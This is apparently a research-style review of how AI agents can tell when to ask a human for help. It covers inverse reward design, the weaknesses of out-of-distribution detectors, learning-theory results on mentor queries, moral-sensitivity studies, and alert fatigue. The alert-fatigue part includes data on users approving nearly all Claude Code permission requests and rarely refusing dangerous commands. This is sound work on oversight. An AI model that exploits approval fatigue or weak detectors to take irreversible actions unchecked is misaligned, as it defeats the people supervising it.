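Nobody had to list lava in advance, which is an advantage over the triggers in the previous section. But the robot doesn't know that lava is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the gold were just as unfamiliar, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the agent ask a person to compare possible reward functions in the training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) has the agent also ask about new environments it meets in use, and plan cautiously while it is still learning.

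By asking questions, the agent can find out about the gold. But it would still have no reason to ask about lava before a harmless kind of gravel, because training didn't determine the weight for either one.

The method also depends on how the designer describes the world. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no set of weights would represent what Alice wants. The cautious planner also needs a reference point, much like the baselines in irreversibility measures, because adding a constant to the terrain numbers can change which path looks safest. In these tests, the best reference point was the average of the terrain the robot would have crossed in training, probably because the training and test worlds were so similar.

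### What common detectors measure

When a robot works from photographs or text rather than a neat list of terrains, engineers often rely on out-of-distribution detectors, programs that score how likely it is that an input comes from outside the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors measure something else.

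Some detectors flag inputs whose features inside a network are far from those of the training examples. But training doesn't push a network to learn features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

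Other detectors flag inputs that the network can't label confidently. They miss unfamiliar inputs that it does label confidently, which *CORE* (2026) calls a fundamental blind spot. They also tend to flag familiar pictures that contain two things, because either label could be right. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 models. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

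Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but improvement is slow. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though no real detector could see the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier still had more than 5 per cent error when separating a difficult set of new images from the familiar ones.

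Distance-based detectors improved by more than ten percentage points on average when the researchers compared only the most useful features. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so engineers can't choose them well without knowing what kind of novelty they are looking for.

Training a network on examples of "anything else" has the same weakness. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which look like cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

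Most of these tests used image classifiers. A large language model at a clinic would have much richer concepts and could probably describe what is unusual about a request. But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't reliably detect important ones. A folder with a Finnish name might be new to the clinic without mattering to anyone, while moving the medical notes matters but looks like an ordinary file move.

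### A mentor for mistakes that can't be repaired

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove what an agent could and couldn't guarantee if it had a reliable way to measure how similar two situations are. Most learning algorithms try everything to see what works, which is unsuitable when a mistake could cause a catastrophe, defined in the paper as irreparable harm.

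The agent works for *T* rounds. In round *t* it sees an input *x<sub>t</sub>* and either takes an action *y<sub>t</sub>* or asks a mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π<sup>m</sup>, a rule that gives an action for every input, and when asked, tells the agent the policy's action for *x<sub>t</sub>*. The agent gets no other feedback, so it never finds out how risky an action was.

Let μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the chance of getting through round *t* without a catastrophe by taking action *y* on input *x*, provided there hasn't been one already. The chance of getting through the whole job is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

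$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round penalises small risks much more than averaging them does. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. In ordinary online learning, the goal is only for the average regret per round to fall towards zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to fall towards zero while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

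The mentor may be imperfect. An agent with no regret is as safe as the mentor, so if the manager acting as mentor would have approved a disastrous deletion, the agent incurs no regret by carrying it out.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

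If the agent is in situation *x* but does what the mentor would do in situation *x′*, the risk changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. This involves several assumptions about similarity:

- *n* numbers describe each situation, and the straight-line distance between these points measures how different two situations are. (Other ways of measuring distance could also work.)
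- A single number *L* is large enough for every pair of situations in every round.
- The agent can find the exact distance to the nearest relevant situation it has asked about. It doesn't need to know *L* or what the *n* numbers stand for.

### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization, an agent can't always be safe without constant help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its expected regret in the worst case approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows *L* and all the inputs in advance.

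The proof uses a world where each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and which one is safe varies without a pattern. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

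Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections, where it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. The worst of these actions has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. Few managers would want to be asked about a risk that small, yet the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

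### How the agent decides when to ask

In that world, the mentor's rule has no pattern for an agent to learn. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary online setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. They use two measures of how hard a class is to learn.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force even the best learner to make. If it is finite, the guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class has a matching rule for each possible pattern of answers. If only the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee requires "smooth" inputs, which come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on a few possibilities.

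For example, a manager might delete every folder above a certain age. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would delete the newer of two folders and keep the older. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent could keep presenting folders with ages closer and closer to the cut-off. The clinic's agent could learn the rule only if its folders had a reasonable spread of ages.

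The agent follows a fairly simple procedure:

1. It replaces the class of policies with a finite list of candidates that approximates it, and gives each candidate the same weight.
2. In each round it asks the mentor with some small probability, whatever the input is. After an answer, it lowers the weight of every candidate that disagreed.
3. If it didn't ask, it chooses a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and gets a proposed action from it.
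4. It looks at the situations it has previously asked about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If this is more than a set distance away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Adjusting the weights makes wrong actions rare. The distance check limits the harm from each one, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor did the same thing in a similar situation.

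In a small example, the clinic's agent describes each folder by its age in years and how many times people opened it last year. The set distance is 2. The manager has told the agent to delete a nine-year-old folder that nobody had opened and to keep a five-year-old folder that people had opened four times.

The agent now proposes to delete some eight-and-a-half-year-old rotas that nobody has opened. They are 0.5 away from the folder the manager deleted, so it goes ahead. It also proposes to delete some five-year-old training slides that people opened three times. The slides are only 1 away from the folder she kept, but the agent is proposing a deletion, so it compares them with the folder she deleted. They are 5 away from that folder, so it asks.

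With a suitable choice of the set distance, Plaut and colleagues obtain these limits on expected regret and on the expected number of questions, *Q<sub>T</sub>*:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \in O\Big(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] \in O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\big(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\big)\Big)$$

*O* means "at most a constant times", *d* is the dimension of the class, σ measures how spread out the inputs are, and *D* is the largest distance between any two inputs. If an opponent chooses the inputs, σ drops out. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question fall towards zero. The set distance depends on *T*, so an agent with a longer job is stricter from the start about what counts as familiar. The result therefore doesn't mean that any one agent gets safer the longer it runs.

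### When actions change what comes next

These results compare the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A real agent also has tasks to do, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an agent that must earn a high reward in a world where it can't always return to earlier states and is never reset.

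An agent in such a world can't learn safely by trial and error. For example, one untried action might lead to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it has to guess unless it has a mentor to ask.

They judge the agent by the total reward it earns on its own path, compared with what the mentor would have earned on his. An agent that made one terrible choice therefore can't redeem itself by doing as well as possible afterwards. The proof has three steps:

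1. An ordinary learner that hears the right answer after every round still does well if it asks only in randomly chosen rounds.
2. If this learner also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar, it avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
3. Any agent that can reliably do that will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third step is the surprising one, since avoiding disaster isn't usually enough to do a job well. It works here because the guarantee in the second step covers every kind of irreparable harm that satisfies local generalization, including ending up in worse states than the mentor would. If *R* is the limit on the total harm and each round's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent earns at most (*T* + 1) × *R* less than the mentor over *T* rounds. With a million rounds and a limit of 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the most the agent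 could earn.

Here local generalization must also apply to state transitions. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state, it should reach each possible next state with nearly the same probability as the mentor would.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The list of candidate policies is expensive to compute, and the agent has to observe the complete state of the world. The number of questions is also a problem, because it grows in proportion to *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is again how many numbers describe a situation. With a million rounds, this gives:

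| Numbers describing a situation | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

(These figures leave out constants and come from an upper limit, so they show how quickly the burden grows and can't predict how many questions a real agent would ask.)

The agent asks so many questions partly because it starts with no experience and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number.

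### Never wrong, but allowed not to know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. The learner must never give a wrong answer, but it may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it is then given the right answer. It can meet this standard by keeping every hypothesis that fits what it has seen and answering only when they all agree.

This can be much harder than learning with few mistakes. Suppose exactly one of the clinic's 1,000 folders matters, and it looks like the rest. The agent considers them one at a time and finds out after each whether it was the one. An agent that may make mistakes can say every time that the folder doesn't matter, and it will be wrong only once. An agent that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 999 times, because the important folder could be any of those it hasn't yet considered.

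The first agent has an excellent record, but its one mistake is about the only folder that matters.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) examines what happens between these extremes. Given 1,000 hypotheses about yes-or-no questions, with one hypothesis being right, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" up to 999 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it never needs to say this more than 43 times, because it can go with the majority whenever few enough hypotheses disagree. If it must always answer, it can follow the majority every time and make at most nine mistakes.

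A learner of this kind also needs the right hypothesis to be among those it considers. Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. One variant can work without the right hypothesis, but the number of answers it needs from people may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Plaut and colleagues' agent also needs the mentor's policy to belong to a class it knows. But it may make mistakes in situations close to one it has asked about, because local generalization ensures that those mistakes do little harm. Plaut and colleagues also prove that local generalization, or something like it, is necessary. Without it, the agent might have to get every choice right, which it can't do while asking only rarely, even if the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

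### What the distance has to know

The clinic's scanned letters are in a nine-year-old folder that nobody opened last year. The folder's distance from the one the manager deleted is 0, so the agent deletes it without asking. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because local generalization fails here. The two folders have identical descriptions, but only one is harmless to delete, so no value of *L* is large enough.

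The designers could add a third number to the description, 1 for a folder that contains letters and 0 for any other. The scanned letters are then 1 away from the deleted folder, which is within the set distance of 2, so the agent still deletes them. If the designers use 5 instead of 1, the agent asks. They have to know that letters might make a difference and that the difference could be large compared with a few years of age.

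Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would put the two spots close together when they should be far apart. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced description would represent them as dissimilar. That's true, but whoever or whatever produced that description would already have to know about the jump.

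They also stress that the agent needs only the distances, which are easier to obtain than a suitable description of the world. An out-of-distribution detector could, in principle, supply these distances. But they acknowledge that their proof requires perfect distances and that perfect detection is a major open problem. Li and colleagues' results suggest that current detectors often measure the wrong differences.

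A distance measure can exaggerate the differences between situations without making the agent less safe, because local generalization sets only an upper limit on how much the risk can change. The agent will just ask more often. The agent becomes unsafe when the measured distance between two situations is too small to reflect a difference that matters.

This gives some support to drawing a broad boundary that includes everything people might care about. Designers can add one number for letters, one for who can read a file and one for promises, without knowing which matters most. But as the table shows, each added number can greatly increase how often the agent has to ask. As with the earlier triggers, designers need some knowledge of people to leave out the differences that nobody minds.

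The distance still contains much less information than the mentor's policy. It can show that the medical notes are unlike the holiday rota without showing where either should go, which the agent learns from the manager. So an agent given a suitable distance can detect unfamiliar choices long before it can resolve them. But a distance based only on disks, file sizes and the number of readers would put the notes right next to the rota. To separate them, it has to reflect that health information is different, which the clinic's other triggers also failed to do.

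A recent robot gets this kind of knowledge from a language model. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) teach a robot arm from demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. If the demonstrations consistently keep the cup upright, the robot infers that this matters. If the cup passes a laptop on the table at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot says it is unsure how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations.

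The distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen vary too, but the person doesn't care about those distances. In some of the simulations, Merker and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.2 to identify the features a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well. The robot then looked for gaps only among those features. It generally learned what the simulated person wanted faster than robots that asked about random features.

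They also tried the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot learned more from demonstrations when it had named the feature it was unsure about, although much of the benefit came from knowing which feature to give more weight to afterwards. The experimenters made sure it always named the right feature, so this test doesn't show that a robot can find the question itself.

The language model only had to output yes or no for each feature, which is far less than fully describing how much people care about laptops and coffee. But the robot never asks about a feature that the model has ruled out, even if that feature varies a lot in the demonstrations. For example, if someone's bowl had belonged to her grandmother, the robot would treat it like any other bowl.

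## Are detecting a moral issue and judging it separate skills?

The coffee-carrying robot got its sense of what matters from a language model, which had learned it from people's writing. People vary in how well they notice moral issues and in how well they resolve them. If the same people were always good at both, they would probably be using the same knowledge for both. Psychologists have been testing whether the two abilities go together since the 1980s, often with dental students.

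### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components:

- **sensitivity**, which is awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different things one could do;
- **judgement**, which is working out which of those things is morally most justified;
- **motivation**, which is putting moral values ahead of others, such as income;
- **character**, which is having the persistence and skill to carry the decision out.

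Rest's sensitivity is close to detection. His judgement corresponds more loosely to resolution, because it is about what is right, while resolution is about what a principal would want or endorse. Rest thought that a well-meaning person could fail at any of the four components. He didn't think people always go through them in order, since someone may be halfway through deciding what is fair before noticing a person they had overlooked.

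*Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews how researchers have measured moral sensitivity. It opens with a recall coordinator at Ford who had reports and photographs of Pintos that had caught fire when hit from behind. Several people had died in one of the cars, but he voted against a recall. He later wrote that thinking about people's lives had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". He had the facts, so whether he failed to detect the moral issue depends on what detection includes. Some researchers count only recognising the issue, while others also require an emotional response or some sense of how important the issue is. An AI system deciding when to escalate needs to recognise moral issues and have a rough sense of their importance, but it doesn't need an emotional response.

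### Testing dental students

In a 1985 study that Jordan reviews, Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague tested dental students for both sensitivity and judgement.

They measured sensitivity with the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test. *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (Bebeau, 2008) describes the current version, in which students listen to short recorded dramas about common problems in dental practice. The students then take over the dentist's part, say what they would say to the patient, and answer questions about how they understood the situation. Raters score how well each student noticed what was special about the patient and recognised the dentist's responsibilities. They ignore the quality of the solution, so a student who notices a problem but handles it badly can still get full marks.

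To measure judgement, they used Rest's Defining Issues Test, which has six stories about moral dilemmas, each with a list of 12 considerations. Students say what the main character should do, then rate and rank the considerations by importance. The usual score reflects how much weight students give to considerations that appeal to moral ideals rather than to personal interests or existing rules.

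The correlation between the two scores was 0.51 for first-year students and 0.24 for third-year students, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Based on the squared correlations, one score could account for about 26 per cent of the variation in the other among first-years and 6 per cent among third-years.

Some of the gap between the two scores is measurement error. The sensitivity test's reliability, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.61 for first-years and 0.78 for third-years. If the judgement test had a reliability of 0.8, the usual correction would raise the correlations to about 0.73 and 0.30. So the two skills may have been fairly closely linked in the first-years. The third-years had higher sensitivity scores, which suggests that dental training helps people notice these issues.

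A later study, *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013), used records from 385 dental students. The original raters had disagreed too much about sensitivity, so the researchers had the answers of 120 randomly selected students rescored. Correlations among the measures of all four components ranged from −0.08 to 0.34. The correlation between sensitivity and judgement was therefore at most 0.34, so each score accounted for at most 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

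Bebeau also tested 41 dentists whom a licensing board had sent for ethics instruction. Eight had provided specialist care below a specialist's standard, and all eight had acceptable sensitivity scores but low judgement scores. Other dentists had committed insurance fraud, apparently to get patients the care they needed, and the tests helped trace such failings to sensitivity, to carrying out decisions, or to both. This is clearer evidence that people can detect issues they can't resolve well than that they can resolve issues they have trouble detecting.

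### What a weak correlation leaves open

These studies suggest that a person can be good at one skill without being good at the other, but they don't show which is easier. A correlation depends on whether the same people do well on both tests, not on how well people do overall. If every dental student had scored half as high on sensitivity, the correlation with judgement would have been the same. The average scores can't be compared directly either, because the two tests don't share a scale.

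The studies also don't show that a system could detect moral issues without most of a value model. All the students were adults who had spent their lives among other people, and both skills may depend on knowledge they all shared. Similarly, height may be only weakly related to scoring among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but it matters more among people in general. An AI system could lack knowledge that every dental student has.

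We can also gauge how hard detection is for people by how much they miss. Jordan describes a study in which people watched a television news story about a hit-and-run accident. The researchers told them they wanted opinions about television news, without mentioning ethics. On average, viewers identified about 5 of the story's 10 general characteristics, but only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in how it was reported and 1.7 of the 6 groups of people affected. The count treats all issues alike, so viewers may have missed mainly minor ones. But the study is closer than the dental test to what an agent has to do, because people taking the dental test knew it was about ethics.

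Factual knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to detect moral issues. Some researchers measure ethical sensitivity by asking people to list the ethical issues in a case. Hébert, Meslin and Dunn did this in Toronto in *Measuring the ethical sensitivity of medical students* (1992). Jordan reports that in an earlier study of this kind, medical students listed more technical issues with each year of training. Second-years also listed more ethical issues than first-years, but third-years did not.

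People do seem to use something like a coarse trigger, though. In another study that Jordan reviews, professionals who gather information about business competitors were more likely to recognise a moral issue when the consequences were larger and when they thought there was more social agreement about the issue. An agent could learn about that agreement only by knowing what people think.

### Can anyone see what matters without knowing what to do?

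Philosophers disagree about whether noticing moral issues is a separate ability. Barbara Herman, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, thinks people need "rules of moral salience" to pick out, before they deliberate, the features of a situation that need moral attention. On Kant's theory, a person tests a planned action by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. But the test works only if the action is suitably described. Someone who describes lying to a patient as "keeping him cheerful" may never ask whether it's all right to deceive him. If she had a rule of salience about deception, she would know that the lie needs moral attention, but not whether it is wrong.

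If Herman is right, a detector could have the rules of salience and leave the deliberation to its principal, much like the earlier agent with a list of concerns but no weights. It would still need some moral knowledge, because the rules are a form of it.

John McDowell holds that seeing what is salient is itself an exercise of virtue. Suppose a man at a clinic's front desk lowers his voice and looks over his shoulder. A kind receptionist sees that he doesn't want the waiting room to hear, and that this matters more than the queue behind him. She doesn't then have to work out that she should take him somewhere private. On McDowell's view, seeing the situation correctly already involves seeing what it calls for, and nobody can write this ability down as a set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* calls it a prominent position that the relevant considerations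 can't be codified.

This implies that a system without virtue can't see everything a virtuous person sees, however many rules it has. But an agent that can escalate needs to notice less than the receptionist. It only has to recognise that the man's privacy might matter, and a con artist could do that. McDowell's view gives us a reason to expect such an agent to miss some cases that a kind person would catch, but we can't tell from it how many.

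A good detector of moral issues may not need rules. Tsu defends particularists, who deny that rules are essential to moral perception, against generalists, who think they are. If the particularists are right, developers can't write a complete list of what a language model should notice, but they could still train it on examples, as they already do.

On either view, a person who misses what is salient may not know she has missed anything. The dissertation *Mistakes We Make* calls this "perceptual failure". She takes the situation to be morally neutral, so even if she is good at working out what she ought to do, she never starts.

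### Language models and the cat inspector

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have the same problem. They gave people and six models short stories and asked them to identify up to five morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and say what other information they would need.

The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research. In one of them, a technology reviewer finds that a product is poor and potentially harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly, and perhaps damage the company's reputation, or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company. The text of the story already includes both sides of the dilemma.

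The second experiment used 12 new stories with less moral language and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan, who volunteers at a cat rescue, visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The day is warm after rain, a train goes by, and dogs bark. The woman there wears a ragged sweater, and boxes and bags cover the floors. Her three young children are thin, their clothes have holes in them, and they try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. The story never mentions neglect, and a reader who thinks only about the cat will probably conclude that he has nothing left to do.

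Nearly 600 assessors in each experiment compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into a score β for each model, with the human answers at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

For identifying the morally relevant features, their scores work out as follows:

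| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published stories | Preferred to the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. But no model was significantly worse at explaining why the features it identified mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion. So compared with people, these models were weakest at detection. This is some evidence against the idea that detection is the easy part, although the models may have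 looked weak only because people are especially good at it.

Kilov and colleagues also had professional philosophers answer the new stories, and assessors rated them no better than other people on any task. Their training in moral reasoning apparently didn't help them notice more relevant features or reach conclusions that assessors preferred. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what further information would be relevant, but worse at finding the relevant features.

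The differences are small, however, and the comparison has several weaknesses. For each story, the researchers used the best of several human answers but only the first answer from each model, so a typical person might not have beaten any of the models. On the new stories, an average of 73 per cent of the assessors who compared the same two answers agreed on which was better, but eight people choosing at random would average about 64 per cent. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may also have responded to differences in style.

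More importantly, the two experiments used different stories, so irrelevant detail may not explain the change in results. For instance, the models may have seen the published stories in training. A better test would give the models the same story with and without the irrelevant detail.

Listing the relevant features also requires more than escalating does. An agent in Ethan's position would only need to notice one serious feature, such as the state of the children, and ask about it. It could miss four others and still prevent the worst mistake.

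### Why ready-made dilemmas test only resolution

The published stories leave little for a reader to detect. According to Kilov and colleagues, authors usually keep the details that obviously matter and cut incidental ones, such as the weather and the furniture. They use words like "steal" and "lie", which already suggest that something is wrong, and end with a choice between two actions. Readers also assume that an author mentions things for a reason, so they can treat every remaining detail as relevant.

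The Defining Issues Test supplies the considerations as well as the dilemma, so someone can score highly on it without ever having noticed a moral problem unprompted.

A test made of ready-made dilemmas can make the wrong agent look better. Suppose the clinic tries two agents on 100 choices that matter. When someone points out the issue, the first agent answers well in 95 cases and the second in 70. Working alone, the first notices that 40 of the choices matter and the second notices 80. The first would score higher on the test, but the manager would be much safer with the second, because it would bring her twice as many of the choices she needs to make.

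Later work addresses what to measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a road map in which Haas and colleagues say that tests of moral competence have to deal with morally irrelevant considerations as well as relevant ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline. Neither proposal shows whether current models would still do worse than people on stories like Ethan's. Kilov and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well notice the children.

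Even in Ethan's story, each model had a large hint, because it was told in the instructions to expect questions about "moral aspects of the given story".

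## What happens when coarse triggers are put to work?

Few of the things an agent does in ordinary work matter enough to ask about, so even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly needless questions.

In an invented example, the clinic's agent performs 1,000 actions in a month, and 8 of them matter. Its coarse triggers catch 90 per cent of those 8 and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 992. The manager gets about 7 useful questions and 50 needless ones. About seven in every eight questions therefore waste her time, even though the triggers sound accurate.

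In general, if a share *r* of actions matters, and the triggers catch a share *s* of those and wrongly flag a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{share of questions that are useful} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

When *r* is this small, the result depends mostly on *f*:

| Triggers | Useful questions | Needless questions | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.2 | 49.6 | 13% |
| Catch all 8 | 8 | 49.6 | 14% |
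| Wrongly flag 2.5% | 7.2 | 24.8 | 23% |
| Wrongly flag 0.7% | 7.2 | 6.9 | 51% |

Catching every action that matters would hardly change the manager's inbox. To make half of the questions she receives useful, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about a seventh of their earlier level, which would require building more knowledge of what people care about into the trigger.

### How people respond to needless questions

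Hospitals have used coarse triggers for years. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of them, depending on the study.

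Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, so the overrides don't prove that doctors had stopped reading the alerts. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and a simple trigger may not take these into account.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are using good judgement or acting out of habit. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode 93 per cent of dose warnings, and reviewers agreed with 88.8 per cent of those decisions. In another, doctors overrode about 87 per cent of warnings about drug interactions, and reviewers agreed with none of those decisions. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and all five reported that inappropriate overrides increased them.

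The problem that coarse triggers can cause is usually called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, so that they also overlook the warnings that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses reported on themselves at a single point in time, so the study can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

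There is now similar evidence about AI agents. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure is as hard to interpret as the doctors' override rates.

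There is clearer evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

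The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the clinic's manager would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. These two facts explain the decline within sessions less well, although testers who clicked through everything may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

If the manager does no better than the testers, and the right answer to all 7 useful questions is no, she will stop about one bad action a month. So although the triggers detect 90 per cent of the actions that matter, the clinic prevents only about one in eight.

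The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

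Claude Code's users are much more critical when they can see what the agent intends. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some presumably reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but users can't be approving plans by reflex.

Fatigue also makes a principal's approvals a less reliable guide for an agent learning what the principal wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the clinic's agent treats 200 hurried approvals as evidence of what the manager wants, it will ask her less often about the kinds of action she has stopped checking.

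### How often Claude Code stops, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared how often Claude Code asks for clarification with how often people interrupt it. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

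That suggests some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), then to gather test results or diagnostic information (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent) and request missing passwords or access (12 per cent). Only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before taking an action. So the headline comparison is mainly about missing information, and is much weaker evidence of whether the agent notices that a mistake would be serious.

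Users can interrupt an agent even when it hasn't realised that anything is wrong, which gives them some protection against the cases it misses. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. The experienced users also approved everything automatically in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic thinks people move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits code over half an hour, but it works less well when an agent can delete a folder in half a second, before the user has time to react.

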